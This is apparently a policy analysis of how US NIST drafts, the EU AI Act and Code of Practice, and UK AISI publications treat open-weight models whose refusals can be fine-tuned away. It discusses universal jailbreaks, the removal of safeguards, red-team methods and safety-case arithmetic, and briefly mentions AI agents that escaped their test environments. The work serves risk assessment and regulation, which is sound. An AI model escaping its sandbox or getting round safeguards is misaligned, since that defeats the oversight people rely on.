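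The release decision therefore depends on residual risk, which for an open-weight model depends heavily on *k*, and NIST gives no method for estimating *k*. NIST asks developers to consider the level of access, but does not mention in these three practices that refusal training loses most of its value once users have the weights. An open-weight developer could measure how much refusals reduce risk in a chat window and subtract that full amount from its estimate of risk before safeguards.

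The institute also suggests a margin of safety, a buffer for uncertainty in the estimate. The two drafts define it differently. In July 2024, the U.S. AI Safety Institute placed the margin between the estimated risk and the organisation's risk tolerance. If *R* is the estimate, *m* the margin and *T* the tolerance, a developer would release the model only if:

*R* + *m* ≤ *T*

In its January 2025 draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute defined the safety margin as the gap between the estimated risk, with safeguards counted, and the risk the developer expects in the real world. The margin became an allowance for error in the estimate, so adding it to the estimate gives the likely real risk. A developer that compares this sum with its risk tolerance is applying the same test as in the earlier draft, but the recommendation on the margin no longer mentions tolerance. In both drafts, the institute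 proposes a larger margin for more severe or less certain risks and mentions that attackers may learn new ways around the safeguards after release.

An open-weight developer could use the margin to cover the removal of refusals, but it would be poorly suited to that purpose. In the cyber example, the estimate with full credit for safeguards was 0.025*B. The margin would have to be nine times that estimate to reach the 0.25*B that applies if everyone removes the safeguards. A margin makes more sense for what a developer can't foresee or measure. The removal of refusals belongs in the estimate itself because it is easy to foresee and a developer can measure its effect before release with few resources.

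The institute clearly knew that people can remove safeguards. Its list of possible mitigations, in Appendix B, includes training methods that make it harder to fine-tune safeguards away. There, the institute also warns that customers who fine-tune a model through a service can make it refuse less often. It asks developers to consider that, once weights are widely available, their options for rolling back the release or preventing further sharing and modification are "severely limited". For published weights, it suggests that developers set up a channel for learning about misuse and work with hosting platforms against versions that people distribute to increase misuse. This advice is sensible, but it appears in a list of options, and the institute does not say whether it should change how developers calculate residual risk.

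### What changed between the drafts

Between July 2024 and January 2025, the institute weakened some passages and made others more explicit. The table compares the passages relevant to removable safeguards.

| Point | July 2024 draft | January 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Access assumed in tests of ability | The attacker has the weights and can connect the model to other tools | No stated access; maximise performance by fine-tuning or other means |
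| Testing the model without safeguards | No mention | Consider it, as one of several levels |
| What the red team must show | Verify that a well-resourced red team fails before judging misuse unlikely | Evaluate whether a well-resourced red team can succeed |
| Red-team records | Results at varying levels of access | The level of access and a high-level summary of results |
| Rule for release | Increase access only when misuse risk is adequately managed | Base decisions on the available safeguards and how well they work |
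| If the risk is too high | Modify, delay or cancel the release | Modify or delay the release |
| Effect of sharing weights | Can greatly limit monitoring of misuse and responses to it | Consider how many people get access, and at what level |
| Margin of safety | Between estimated risk and risk tolerance | Between estimated risk and expected real-world risk |

The assumption that an attacker has the weights matters most. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's July 2024 draft told developers to assess what an attacker could achieve with the weights, and it made no exception for closed models. Anyone with the weights can train away the refusals, so a developer that took this seriously would have had to test the model without refusals. The January 2025 draft drops this assumption from its tests of ability, although both drafts advise developers to consider each level of access when red-teaming. The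 January draft instead explicitly suggests testing without safeguards, which makes the idea easier to find in the text but also easier for developers to decline.

The release rule also became looser. The July 2024 draft gave publishing weights as an example of a step developers should take only when they had the risk under control. It also advised developers to look for other ways to spot misuse when people run the model on their own machines. The January 2025 draft replaced that advice with a general phrase about differences in deployment strategy.

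Some of these changes fit NIST's announced purpose. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* describes the new draft as more useful to developers of open models and easier for them to apply in proportion to risk. It also reports that more than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the July 2024 draft.

### What commenters asked for

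Schuett and colleagues wanted the institute to treat open-weight developers differently. They valued open models for aiding research, allowing outside oversight and spreading control more widely. But they pointed out that people can remove the safety measures, that a release is irreversible, and that developers can't keep the model from particular users, such as terrorists. They recommended that developers consider alternatives to publishing weights, assess risks more extensively before publishing the weights of a highly capable model, and not publish a model more capable than any that already exists. The January 2025 draft has no separate set of practices like this for open models.

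They also objected to basing release decisions on estimates of risk, which they considered too unreliable. They preferred capability thresholds, under which a developer may release a model if it lacks certain dangerous abilities or if adequate mitigations are in place. This would separate the two estimates more clearly than the institute did, because the developer would assess the model's abilities before safeguards and consider the safeguards only if those abilities were dangerous. An open-weight developer whose model crossed the threshold would then have to explain why a mitigation that users can remove is adequate.

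The institute moved partly in this direction in its advice on planning. In July 2024, it advised developers to set a level of risk they would not accept. In January 2025, it advised them to choose mitigations suited to the abilities they expected a model to have.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, warned in its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) that evaluations could create a false sense of security because researchers understand AI systems so poorly. It asked for ways to test whether safeguards are adequate, external review of risk thresholds, and "red lines" in AI development. Schuett and colleagues define a red line as a level of ability that is unacceptable whatever mitigations the developer adds, so such a limit would depend entirely on what the model can do before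 safeguards.

MIRI also wanted procedures for quickly withdrawing a model that turns out to be unacceptably dangerous. No such procedure can work once a model's weights are published, which strengthens the case for testing the model without safeguards before release.

### Whether the guidance amounts to a requirement

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, five days after NIST released the second draft. The order had directed the Secretary of Commerce to establish guidelines for red-teaming dual-use models. According to Schuett and colleagues, it had also required developers to notify the Department of Commerce about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share red-team results. The revocation ended both requirements.

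The U.S. AI Safety Institute based the draft on the order, the National AI Initiative Act, which a president can't repeal by order, and an October 2024 national security memorandum that gave the institute the job of issuing guidance on testing. The definition of a dual-use model remains in the draft because the institute reprinted it in the glossary, "for the purposes of these guidelines only". NIST updated its announcement on 4 February 2025, two weeks after the revocation, and was still inviting comments until 15 March. It gave no date for a final version.

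Even before the revocation, the guidance was voluntary, so it could not oblige anyone to test a model without safeguards. It might still have set an expectation that a responsible developer would do so. The best argument that it did comes from reading the practices together. Under Practice 4.1, a developer that plans to publish a model's weights would maximise the model's performance, which means removing refusals. Under Practice 4.2, it would give its red team the weights, since it is about to give them to everyone, and the red team would remove the refusal training with a little fine-tuning. Under Practice 5.1, the developer should have evidence that a safeguard works before relying on it, and the red team's result shows that refusal training does not. The developer should therefore leave refusal training out of its estimate of residual risk and count only more durable measures, such as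 effective filtering of the training data.

This account fairly describes what a conscientious developer would do, but the institute never connects the steps it relies on. Both the advice on levels of access and the advice on testing without safeguards start with "consider", and the institute accepts that developers may use other practices to meet the same objectives. It calls for red-teaming in a "realistic deployment context" (Practice 4.2), which an open-weight developer could take to mean a chat application with the refusals intact. The developer could then count those refusals in full when assessing residual risk, without contradicting the text.

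Developers' later behavior suggests that the expectation was weak. Six months after the second draft, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public evidence that the leading open-weight developers were testing their models without refusals, although OpenAI did test gpt-oss this way before releasing it.

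## Removal of guardrails as a source of risk under the EU AI Act and its code

The EU AI Act is a binding law that covers the most capable models. One of its recitals (the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law) names the removal of guardrails, or safeguards, as something that affects a model's risk. Developers who sign the EU Code agree to test their models at least as hard as a realistic attacker would and to use safeguards that withstand attack. Neither the Act nor the Code explicitly requires testing a model with its refusals removed, but it is hard to see how a signatory that publishes a model's weights could follow the Code without doing so.

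### Which models have systemic risk

The AI Act places its strictest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it defines as a risk specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. The risk must also significantly affect the EU market, through the model's reach or its foreseeable effects on matters such as public health and security, and be able to spread at scale through products built on the model.

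Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes this threshold as "currently under review".

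A common rule of thumb puts training at about six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. For a model with 405 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, that gives:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵

Training a model with eight billion weights on the same data takes about 7 × 10²³ operations, less than a tenth of the threshold. The small models in the main TamperBench comparison therefore probably fall outside the strictest duties unless the Commission designates them.

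A provider above the threshold can contest the presumption. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the provider must show from the model's capabilities that the model does not present a systemic risk. Refusal training would be a weak argument because it leaves the model's knowledge in place.

These rules also apply to companies that give their models away. The Act defines a provider as whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, "whether for payment or free of charge". The EU AI Act's *Article 53* requires all providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A narrow open-source exemption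 lets providers skip the first two duties if they publish the weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence and the model does not have systemic risk.

The EU AI Act's open-source exemption relaxes transparency requirements, but under *Recital 104* a model's openness is not "a sufficient reason" to excuse it from the Act if it presents a systemic risk. This makes sense because publishing weights helps outsiders study a model but does not make it any less useful to somebody building a weapon. The extra duties for models with systemic risk have no open-source exemption, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that they cover open-source models.

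### What the Act requires and what its recitals add

Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets out four extra mandatory duties for providers. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, and assess and mitigate systemic risks, "including their sources". They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack. The article does not mention refusals, fine-tuning or open weights.

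*Recital 110* of the EU AI Act lists factors that influence systemic risk, including conditions of misuse, release and distribution strategies, and "the potential to remove guardrails". Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but don't create duties by themselves. Still, a provider has a legal duty to assess the sources of systemic risk, and lawmakers thought removable guardrails affect that risk. An assessment that ignored them could be challenged as incomplete.

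Under the EU AI Act's *Recital 112*, a provider should notify the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within two weeks after a model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. Early notice is especially important for models planned for open-source release, because compliance measures "may be more difficult to implement" afterwards. The recital supports doing compliance work before publication, and *Recital 114* likewise calls for evaluations before a model first goes on the market. Recital 112 gives no guidance on how much weight a risk assessment should give to a removable safeguard.

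### Which words in the Code bind a signatory

Independent experts drafted the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), which covers systemic risk in a chapter on safety and security. In a statement hosted by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs and vice-chairs say the chapter specifies "a way of complying" with the Act, though following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

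Most of the chapter's operative sentences begin with "Signatories will", and a signatory that doesn't do what follows has broken its commitment. In the chapter's recitals, signatories only "recognise" principles. Anything after "e.g." or "such as" is an example, but the glossary makes whatever follows "including" a minimum requirement.

| Step | Operative words | What binds a signatory |
|---|---|---|
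| Identify risks (Measure 2.1, Appendix 1.3.3) | "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" | Identifying systemic risks binds; this entry is one of many "potential" sources |
| Model the risks (Measure 3.3) | "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods" | The standard binds; the provider writes the scenarios |
| Elicit abilities (Appendix 3.2) | "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" | The match binds; fine-tuning is an example of a method |
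| Choose safeguards (Measure 5.1) | "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" | Robustness binds; fine-tuning attacks are an example of pressure |
| Decide on release (Measures 4.1 and 4.2) | "will only proceed" if the risks are acceptable | The rule binds; the provider sets and justifies the criteria |
| Report to the AI Office (Measure 7.3) | compare risks with safeguards and "with the model fully elicited" | The comparison binds |

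### From the list of sources to the release decision

A provider first identifies its model's systemic risks. Every signatory's list includes four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The provider must also look for other risks and analyse characteristics such as their nature and sources. The code lists removal of guardrails among the possible sources, along with release strategies and vulnerability to theft.

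Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers to assess the sources of every systemic risk. Read literally, the code's instruction to analyse sources is narrower, covering the risks a provider finds for itself but not the four that are automatically on the list. A provider could try to argue that it therefore need not consider the removal of guardrails when it identifies its biological risk. The argument is weak because the Article 55 duty still applies, and because a provider searching for risks to public health would normally find biological weapons anyway.

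The provider then writes scenarios for how each risk could lead to harm. It decides how many to write and in what detail, as long as the result is "appropriate". A provider that publishes its model's weights would struggle to defend scenarios that cover only people using the model through a chat window, since modified copies without safeguards are already common.

The scenarios then determine how thoroughly evaluators must try to bring out the model's abilities. Evaluators have to minimise the risk of underestimating the model, and at least match what the misuse actors in the scenario could get out of it. If those actors can fine-tune the model, the evaluators need an equivalent method. This is a firmer standard than NIST's advice to maximise performance, because it ties the effort to an attacker. But the code does not specify how strong that attacker is. For weight theft, it describes a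 minimum opponent with about ten experienced professionals and a budget of up to EUR 1 million. It gives no such figures for misuse, so one provider might assume a hobbyist with 50 examples and another a laboratory with its own biology data.

The EU code requires a provider to give its evaluation team adequate access, including, as appropriate, to the version with the fewest safety mitigations, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists". The team must also have the engineering support to find and fix "model refusals which might lead to artificially lowered capability estimates". A provider would produce such an estimate if it reported a score of 4% because its model had refused most of the questions. NIST's draft has no equivalent in its practice on measuring ability.

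Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that are robust enough for the way the provider releases the model. Its examples include refusal training, filters on requests and answers, filtering of the training data, and keeping the weights private at first. Under Appendix 3.3, the provider must test its safeguards more thoroughly the more its decision depends on them. It must consider whether they work as planned, whether anyone has circumvented or deactivated them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change.

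To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the provider sets measurable tiers based mainly on what the model can do. At least one must be a tier the model hasn't reached. This is close to the capability thresholds that GovAI wanted NIST to adopt. The provider then adds a safety margin for uncertainty about its safeguards, such as the possibility that people might circumvent, deactivate or subvert them. Like NIST's margin, this is a poor way to account for refusals that people will predictably remove.

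If the risk isn't acceptable, the provider must take steps to make it acceptable, and to ensure it "will remain" so, before going ahead. These steps can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. Nobody can recall published weights, so an open-weight provider has to get this decision right before release.

### One model released in two ways

The invented model from the earlier worked example completed 4% of hazardous biology tasks as shipped, 55% with its refusals removed and 63% after hostile fine-tuning. Here we also assume that its training used more than 10²⁵ operations and that its developer has signed the Code. The developer sets one tier at 50% of the tasks and another at 80%. It promises in its safety framework that any model above the first tier will have safeguards that stop people from getting help with these tasks.

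If the developer keeps the weights and sells access, its main scenario is a customer who tries jailbreaks. A good enough jailbreak could recover most of the hidden ability, so the developer uses 55% as its estimate of what the model can do. That puts the model above the first tier, so it needs safeguards. The developer asks a red team to attack the whole service, including its filters, monitoring and refusals, and the team completes only 6% of the tasks before the developer closes the team's accounts. Refusal training counts here because the red team attacked it under the conditions that real customers would face. The developer can release the model if the remaining risk, with a margin, is acceptable. If the developer also let customers fine-tune the model, the red team would have to test that too. Theft of the weights falls under a separate security commitment.

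If the developer publishes the weights, the main scenario is that someone downloads the model and trains it. The relevant scores are 55% for an attacker who only removes the refusals and 63% for one who also has suitable biology data, both above the first tier. This time the red team also has the weights, so it trains away the refusals and runs the model without the filters. In its report to the AI Office, the developer would have to compare the risk with safeguards to the risk from the fully elicited model, and it would find almost no difference for a determined attacker.

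The Code doesn't automatically forbid publication at this point. The developer could filter hazardous biology out of the training data, retrain the model and repeat the tests. It could also argue that its first tier was too cautious, because a model that completes 63% of these tasks still wouldn't enable a novice to make a weapon. It would then have to record the reason for the new tier in its framework's changelog, and a change made just after a bad result would raise questions. OpenAI had a stronger case for publishing gpt-oss-120b because it relied on test results after hostile fine-tuning rather than on the model's refusals surviving.

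The developer might instead start with the closed service and publish the weights a year later. Under Measure 7.2, it must tell the AI Office about foreseeable conditions under which its justification for the closed release would no longer hold, and publication of the weights is clearly one. The developer must update its report when such a condition arises, but it is less clear whether it must do so before publishing the weights. The update must come before release if the developer has deliberately changed the model, but publishing the same weights arguably changes only who has them. Measure 4.2 offers a better reason to reassess the risks before publication, since it allows a signatory to make a model available only after finding the risks acceptable.

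### Whether refusal training can count for published weights

The Code lists refusal training as an example of a safety mitigation, with no exception for open weights, so a signatory can use it and describe it in its report. But the safeguard must also be "sufficiently robust" against attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the provider distributes the model. Refusal training on published weights doesn't meet this standard against anyone willing to fine-tune, which limits how much of the release decision can rest on it.

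A provider could rightly reply that many people will run the original copy and never alter it. In the earlier formula for residual risk, this means that *k*, the share of attempted misuse through copies with working safeguards, is greater than zero. The size of *k* depends on the harm. If thousands of casual users might each do a little damage, many of them will use the original copy, and its refusals will prevent some of the damage. A biological attack needs only a few determined people, who have a strong reason to look for a copy without refusals. Samwald and colleagues list the ability of a few actors to cause disproportionate harm among the characteristics that contribute to systemic risk.

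A signatory could therefore count refusal training in a model with published weights as a partial safeguard against casual misuse, if it had evidence for the share of misuse it expected the training to prevent. On present evidence, it could not rely on refusals to make a biological weapons risk acceptable. More durable tamper resistance would change this conclusion. Filtering the training data might also change it, provided the filtered model still scored low after someone supplied the missing material.

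A signatory that overestimated how much a model's refusals reduce risk would not be following the Code, but the Code is voluntary, so this would not in itself break the law. However, the signatory could no longer cite the Code as evidence of compliance on this matter, and the Commission could ask whether it had met its duties under Article 55.

### Whether the Code implies a duty to test removal

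The best evidence that the Code implies a duty to assess models without safeguards is its glossary. In risk assessment, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the systemic risk, including the most advanced versions that "have limited or no safety and/or security mitigations". Since "including" sets a minimum, a provider that tests only the version that refuses harmful requests has not assessed the whole model as the Code defines it.

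The required comparison between risk with safeguards and risk at full elicitation also supports testing models with their refusals removed, because the AI Office would learn very little from it if the fully elicited model still refused. The passage on refusals that lower capability scores rules out the easiest way to avoid such testing, which is to improve the prompts a little and report whatever the model then answers. The drafters also ask signatories to read the Code in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. For models with published weights, the standard of matching misuse actors further supports removing refusals in tests, because those actors can remove them too.

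The code does not, however, explicitly require providers to test a model after removing its safeguards. Fine-tuning appears only as an example, the access rule covers a helpful-only version only "if it exists", and under the glossary the meaning of "model" depends on context. Providers also write the risk scenarios, choose the relevant attackers and set the risk tiers. Because scrutiny under the code should be proportionate to the risk, a provider with strong evidence that its model lacks dangerous knowledge might not need to confirm this through expensive adversarial fine-tuning.

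The case for a duty to measure a model's ability without refusals is stronger than the case against it, at least for models with published weights and for dangers such as biological weapons. The provider has more discretion over how to measure this ability than over whether to measure it. If no helpful-only version exists, making one takes little effort, and a multiple-choice test that rarely triggers refusals may be enough to show that a weak model lacks the dangerous ability. For closed models, the glossary and the passage on refusals still support testing without refusals, although the provider can then take into account safeguards that work in its service.

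The Code is much less clear about hostile fine-tuning. A provider could accept that attackers will remove the refusals but assume that they lack the data to teach the model new skills. If a tier were set at 60%, that assumption alone would keep the invented open-weight model below it, at 55%, even though an attacker with biology data could bring the model to 63%. The Code leaves this judgement to the provider, subject to review by the AI Office.

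### Who signed

On 9 September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories of the full Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Mistral and OpenAI have published model weights, so signing the Code is compatible with releasing open weights. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one relevant to removable safeguards.

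Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI, which publish some of the most widely used open-weight models, were not on the list of signatories, although the Commission notes that new signatures can take time to appear. Article 55 applies in full to any of their models that have systemic risk and are on the EU market, but the Code's wording on fine-tuning attacks and elicitation does not bind these companies. They must instead show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance.

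The Code may still influence what the Commission accepts from companies that have not signed it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, described the safety chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models. A non-signatory that ignored the removal of guardrails would have to explain why its method was adequate when signatories had agreed to a stricter one. That comparison puts pressure on the company, but it is a weaker basis for enforcement than a signed commitment.

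### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now evaluate models, restrict market access and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For models already on the market when the duties took effect, the rules become enforceable in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). These models include Meta's Llama-3 family.

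The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. In one, the Office asked developers of advanced models about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. In the other, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and summaries of training data.

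Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) instead links the group of more than 30 to safety and security measures and reports that the group included Chinese companies. The Commission has not named the recipients, so it is unclear whether it has asked any of the large Chinese open-weight developers about safeguards. Arab 48 also notes that a request is not a finding that a company broke the law.

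In November, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the AI Office was still analysing the replies about safety. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the Commission had just sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that escaped their test environments, and Virkkunen said formal investigations were possible. The companies themselves were running the models involved in those incidents. None of these accounts mentions a question about published weights or the removal of refusals, so it is still unknown how much weight the Commission thinks a removable safeguard should have in a risk assessment.

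Signatories to the code give the AI Office their full reports, with redactions only where national security law requires them. They publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards. A signatory could test a model without its refusals and publish only a general description of the result, so outsiders may not learn the details.

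## Worst-case testing in the publications of government AI institutes

Worst-case testing means estimating the most harm a capable attacker could get from a model after altering it, usually through hostile fine-tuning. The EU Code leaves providers to decide how far to take this, and the US draft guidance lists fine-tuning as one option among several. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) explicitly recommends worst-case testing before a developer publishes a model's weights. UK AISI is a government research body founded in 2023 and called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its advice is not binding, and its own published tests of open-weight language models have been much milder.

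### Advice on open-weight releases

*Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, an August 2025 blog post by the UK AI Security Institute, recommends testing a model's abilities under adversarial fine-tuning. It calls this "a crucial step for open-weight releases" because an attacker can fine-tune published weights.

The post sorts the available measures into three groups. Model-based measures are built into the weights, for example by filtering the training data, fine-tuning the model to resist tampering, or marking the weights so that investigators can trace a copy. Scaffolding-based measures are separate tools, such as content filters, that the developer releases with the model. Procedural measures are steps the developer takes, such as releasing the model in stages, publishing documentation, halting downloads, or withholding the weights entirely.

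Researchers on the institute's safeguards team rated each measure and describe the ratings as best guesses. They considered filtering the training data especially important for reducing the risk, and full-access audits especially important for measuring it. In a full-access audit, which counts as a procedural measure, the auditors work directly with the model's weights instead of only sending it questions and reading its answers.

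Audits rank so high largely because most of the other measures are weak. The institute considers released filters useful mainly for preventing accidents and stopping unsophisticated users, and a few dozen training examples can undo current tamper-resistant fine-tuning within minutes. A developer that can't correct a mistake after release needs an accurate estimate of the risk beforehand. Question-and-answer testing alone can't provide one because it covers only the unaltered model.

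The UK AI Security Institute gives audits a clearer role than NIST's draft gives to testing without safeguards, because it wants audits to inform the decision to release a model. It also lists keeping the weights private as a strong defence. However, it doesn't specify what result should stop a release, or how much money or data the imagined attacker should have, even though the TamperBench experiments showed that the choice of attacker can decide the result.

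### Principles for safeguards under the developer's control

Six months earlier, in February 2025, the institute had published advice for a different situation, in which a developer runs the model itself and wants to show that its safeguards work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, and against which attackers.
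2. List the safeguards.
3. Gather evidence that they work, partly through outside testers.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

The institute divides safeguards by their purpose. System safeguards stop users from eliciting harmful behaviour from the system, access safeguards keep attackers from using it at all, and maintenance safeguards keep the others effective over time. Publishing the weights ends the access and maintenance safeguards and leaves mainly the system safeguards built into the model, such as refusal training.

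The principles don't cover security against theft, so they don't address stolen weights. A developer planning an open release could still follow the five steps honestly. It would name an attacker who can fine-tune the model, test the refusals against that attacker, and conclude at the last step that the refusals were insufficient.

### How the example safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an invented developer, building on the institute's five steps. The team included researchers from UK AISI and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

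The hypothetical developer has a model that would be dangerous without safeguards, which it confirms by measuring the abilities of a helpful-only version. The case therefore starts from a safeguards-removed assessment, even though the model stays closed. The developer then has to show that its safeguards bring the expected harm below a fixed limit. The attacker has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

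Experts on the threat write a representative set of harmful requests, and a red team tries to get the safeguarded model to fulfil them. Each answer gets a grade from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model would be without safeguards). This produces a curve for each tester, showing how many requests they got the model to fulfil after a given amount of time. The developer doesn't ban testers' accounts during this exercise, because that would make the results erratic. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around a ban, and the developer adds that time to the curves.

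The next step is an "uplift model", which turns the time lost to safeguards into an estimate of risk. It combines how long novices are willing to keep trying with their chance of success after a given time. A simplified version is:

added harm = *N* × Σ *w*(*t*) × [*p*₁(*t*) − *p*₀(*t*)]

Here *N* is the number of attempts and *w*(*t*) is the share of novices who give up after time *t*. Their chance of succeeding by then is *p*₀(*t*) without the model and *p*₁(*t*) with it.

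Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of the novices give up after four weeks and the other half after 20, and that getting past the safeguards takes ten weeks. The first group gets no help from the model, while the second has ten weeks left to use it.

| Situation | Success within 4 weeks | Success within 20 weeks | Successes per 1,000 attempts | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0% | 1% | 5 | 0 |
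| Model with safeguards | 0% | 2% | 10 | 5 |
| Model without safeguards | 1% | 4% | 25 | 20 |

The developer can offer the model through its service if its limit is ten added successes. But if it publishes the weights, the ten weeks shrink to the time a novice needs to find an altered copy and somewhere to run it. The model could then add up to 20 successes, twice the limit.

### Which steps fail once the weights are public

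Clymer and colleagues limit their argument to safeguards on assistants that people access through a developer's service. Within that limit, the steps of the argument support one another. The table applies the main steps to a model with published weights.

| Claim in the safety case | With published weights |
|---|---|
| The developer can reduce a rising risk within about a month | Fails, because it can't change other people's copies |
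| The safeguards in the test are a cautious stand-in for those in use | Fails for copies without filters or refusals |
| The tests of account bans and rapid fixes are cautious | Fails, because copies need no account and fixes reach only people who install them |
| The safeguards will stay in place and keep working | Fails, because anyone with the weights can remove them |
| The harmful requests in the test are representative | Can still hold |
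| The uplift model caps the risk if the safeguards suddenly stop working | Can still hold, but must cover much more than a month or so |

Clymer and colleagues want the red team's members to be more competent on average than individual novices, so that the test errs on the side of caution. Publishing the weights also makes the red team a less useful guide, because a novice who downloads an altered copy needs none of the red team's skill. People can share jailbreaks for a closed model too, but the hypothetical developer looks for them and updates its model and filters every 24 hours.

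The cap on risk in the last row matters more for an open release than for a closed one. For a closed model, it covers the short period between a sudden failure of the safeguards and the developer's response, which can include restricting access. An open-weight developer can't restrict access to copies people already have, so the cap has to cover the whole time those copies are in use.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* mentions the two remaining arguments as alternatives. One is that society can adapt to the new abilities, for example by securing critical infrastructure against cyberattack. Clymer and colleagues exclude from their scope a version of this argument for open-weight models, which is that the models offset their own danger by making society more resilient.

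The other is an inability argument, that the model isn't capable enough to pose an unacceptable risk even without safeguards. In November 2024, the UK AI Security Institute published a template for inability arguments about cyberattacks, and observed that developers implicitly rely on such arguments whenever they use capability tests to show that a system is safe. OpenAI's case for publishing gpt-oss-120b was an inability argument because it relied on the scores of an adversarially fine-tuned version of the model.

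### What the institute found when it attacked safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, summarises two years of tests on more than 30 advanced systems. The institute found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests, for every system whose safeguards it attacked. With these jailbreaks, the models' answers to prohibited requests were roughly as accurate as those of similar models without safeguards.

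The safeguards on some closed models still made attacks much slower. For one model, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak for questions about biological misuse. For another, released six months later, the expert needed a new jailbreak and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer. It also cautions that these times only measure how long it takes to get a model to comply, and that the answers may be inaccurate or too difficult for a novice to use.

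The UK AI Security Institute reports that safeguards on open-weight models took much less time to break than those on the best-defended closed models. But some closed models were about as easy to attack as open-weight models, either because the company had put less effort into defences or because the request was outside the best-protected subjects. A closed release therefore lets a developer defend a model, but the protection depends on how well the developer does so.

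The institute acknowledges that its tests fall short of the worst case. It often has no way to fine-tune the closed models it tests, doesn't give them the maximum computing power when they run, and doesn't always build special tools for them. Its own results suggest that such effort matters. After two weeks of improvements to the instructions and tools around one leading model, the model's score on a set of practice cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. The improved set-up also needed only about 13% of the ordinary one's text-processing budget to reach a 25% success rate. Anyone can fine-tune open-weight models, so lack of access can't explain limited testing of them.

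The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says the findings will be used to inform policy, but Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* notes that the AI Security Institute was careful not to present them as recommendations. In October 2026 the institute moved closer to recommendations with a post, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*. The institute's *Updates on AISI's work* describes the post as a view of the practices developers most urgently need and of how the institute will develop them with industry and others. That work is still to come, so the post is at most an early step towards a standard.

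### How the institutes test open-weight models themselves

In July 2026 the institute published the results of cyber tests on two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Z.AI's GLM-5.2, as part of a comparison with closed models. The tests consisted of 70 short tasks, each attempted five times, and a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

Safeguards barely affected the results in the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The only refusals it describes came from DeepSeek V4-Pro, which occasionally declined short tasks, usually ones that involved working out how a program operates without its source code. The testers got around the refusals by retrying a few times. Each attempt at a short task, limited to 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text), would cost around three cents, based on the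 $1.19 that a 100-million-token run on the network cost with this model at advertised prices.

The institute does not describe removing the models' refusals or doing any hostile fine-tuning. It made no special effort to improve the models' performance and thinks it probably underestimated their maximum ability slightly. The underestimate may be slight for cyber tasks that the models already attempt, but OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b showed that this would be a poor assumption for biology. The institute itself warns against drawing conclusions about other fields.

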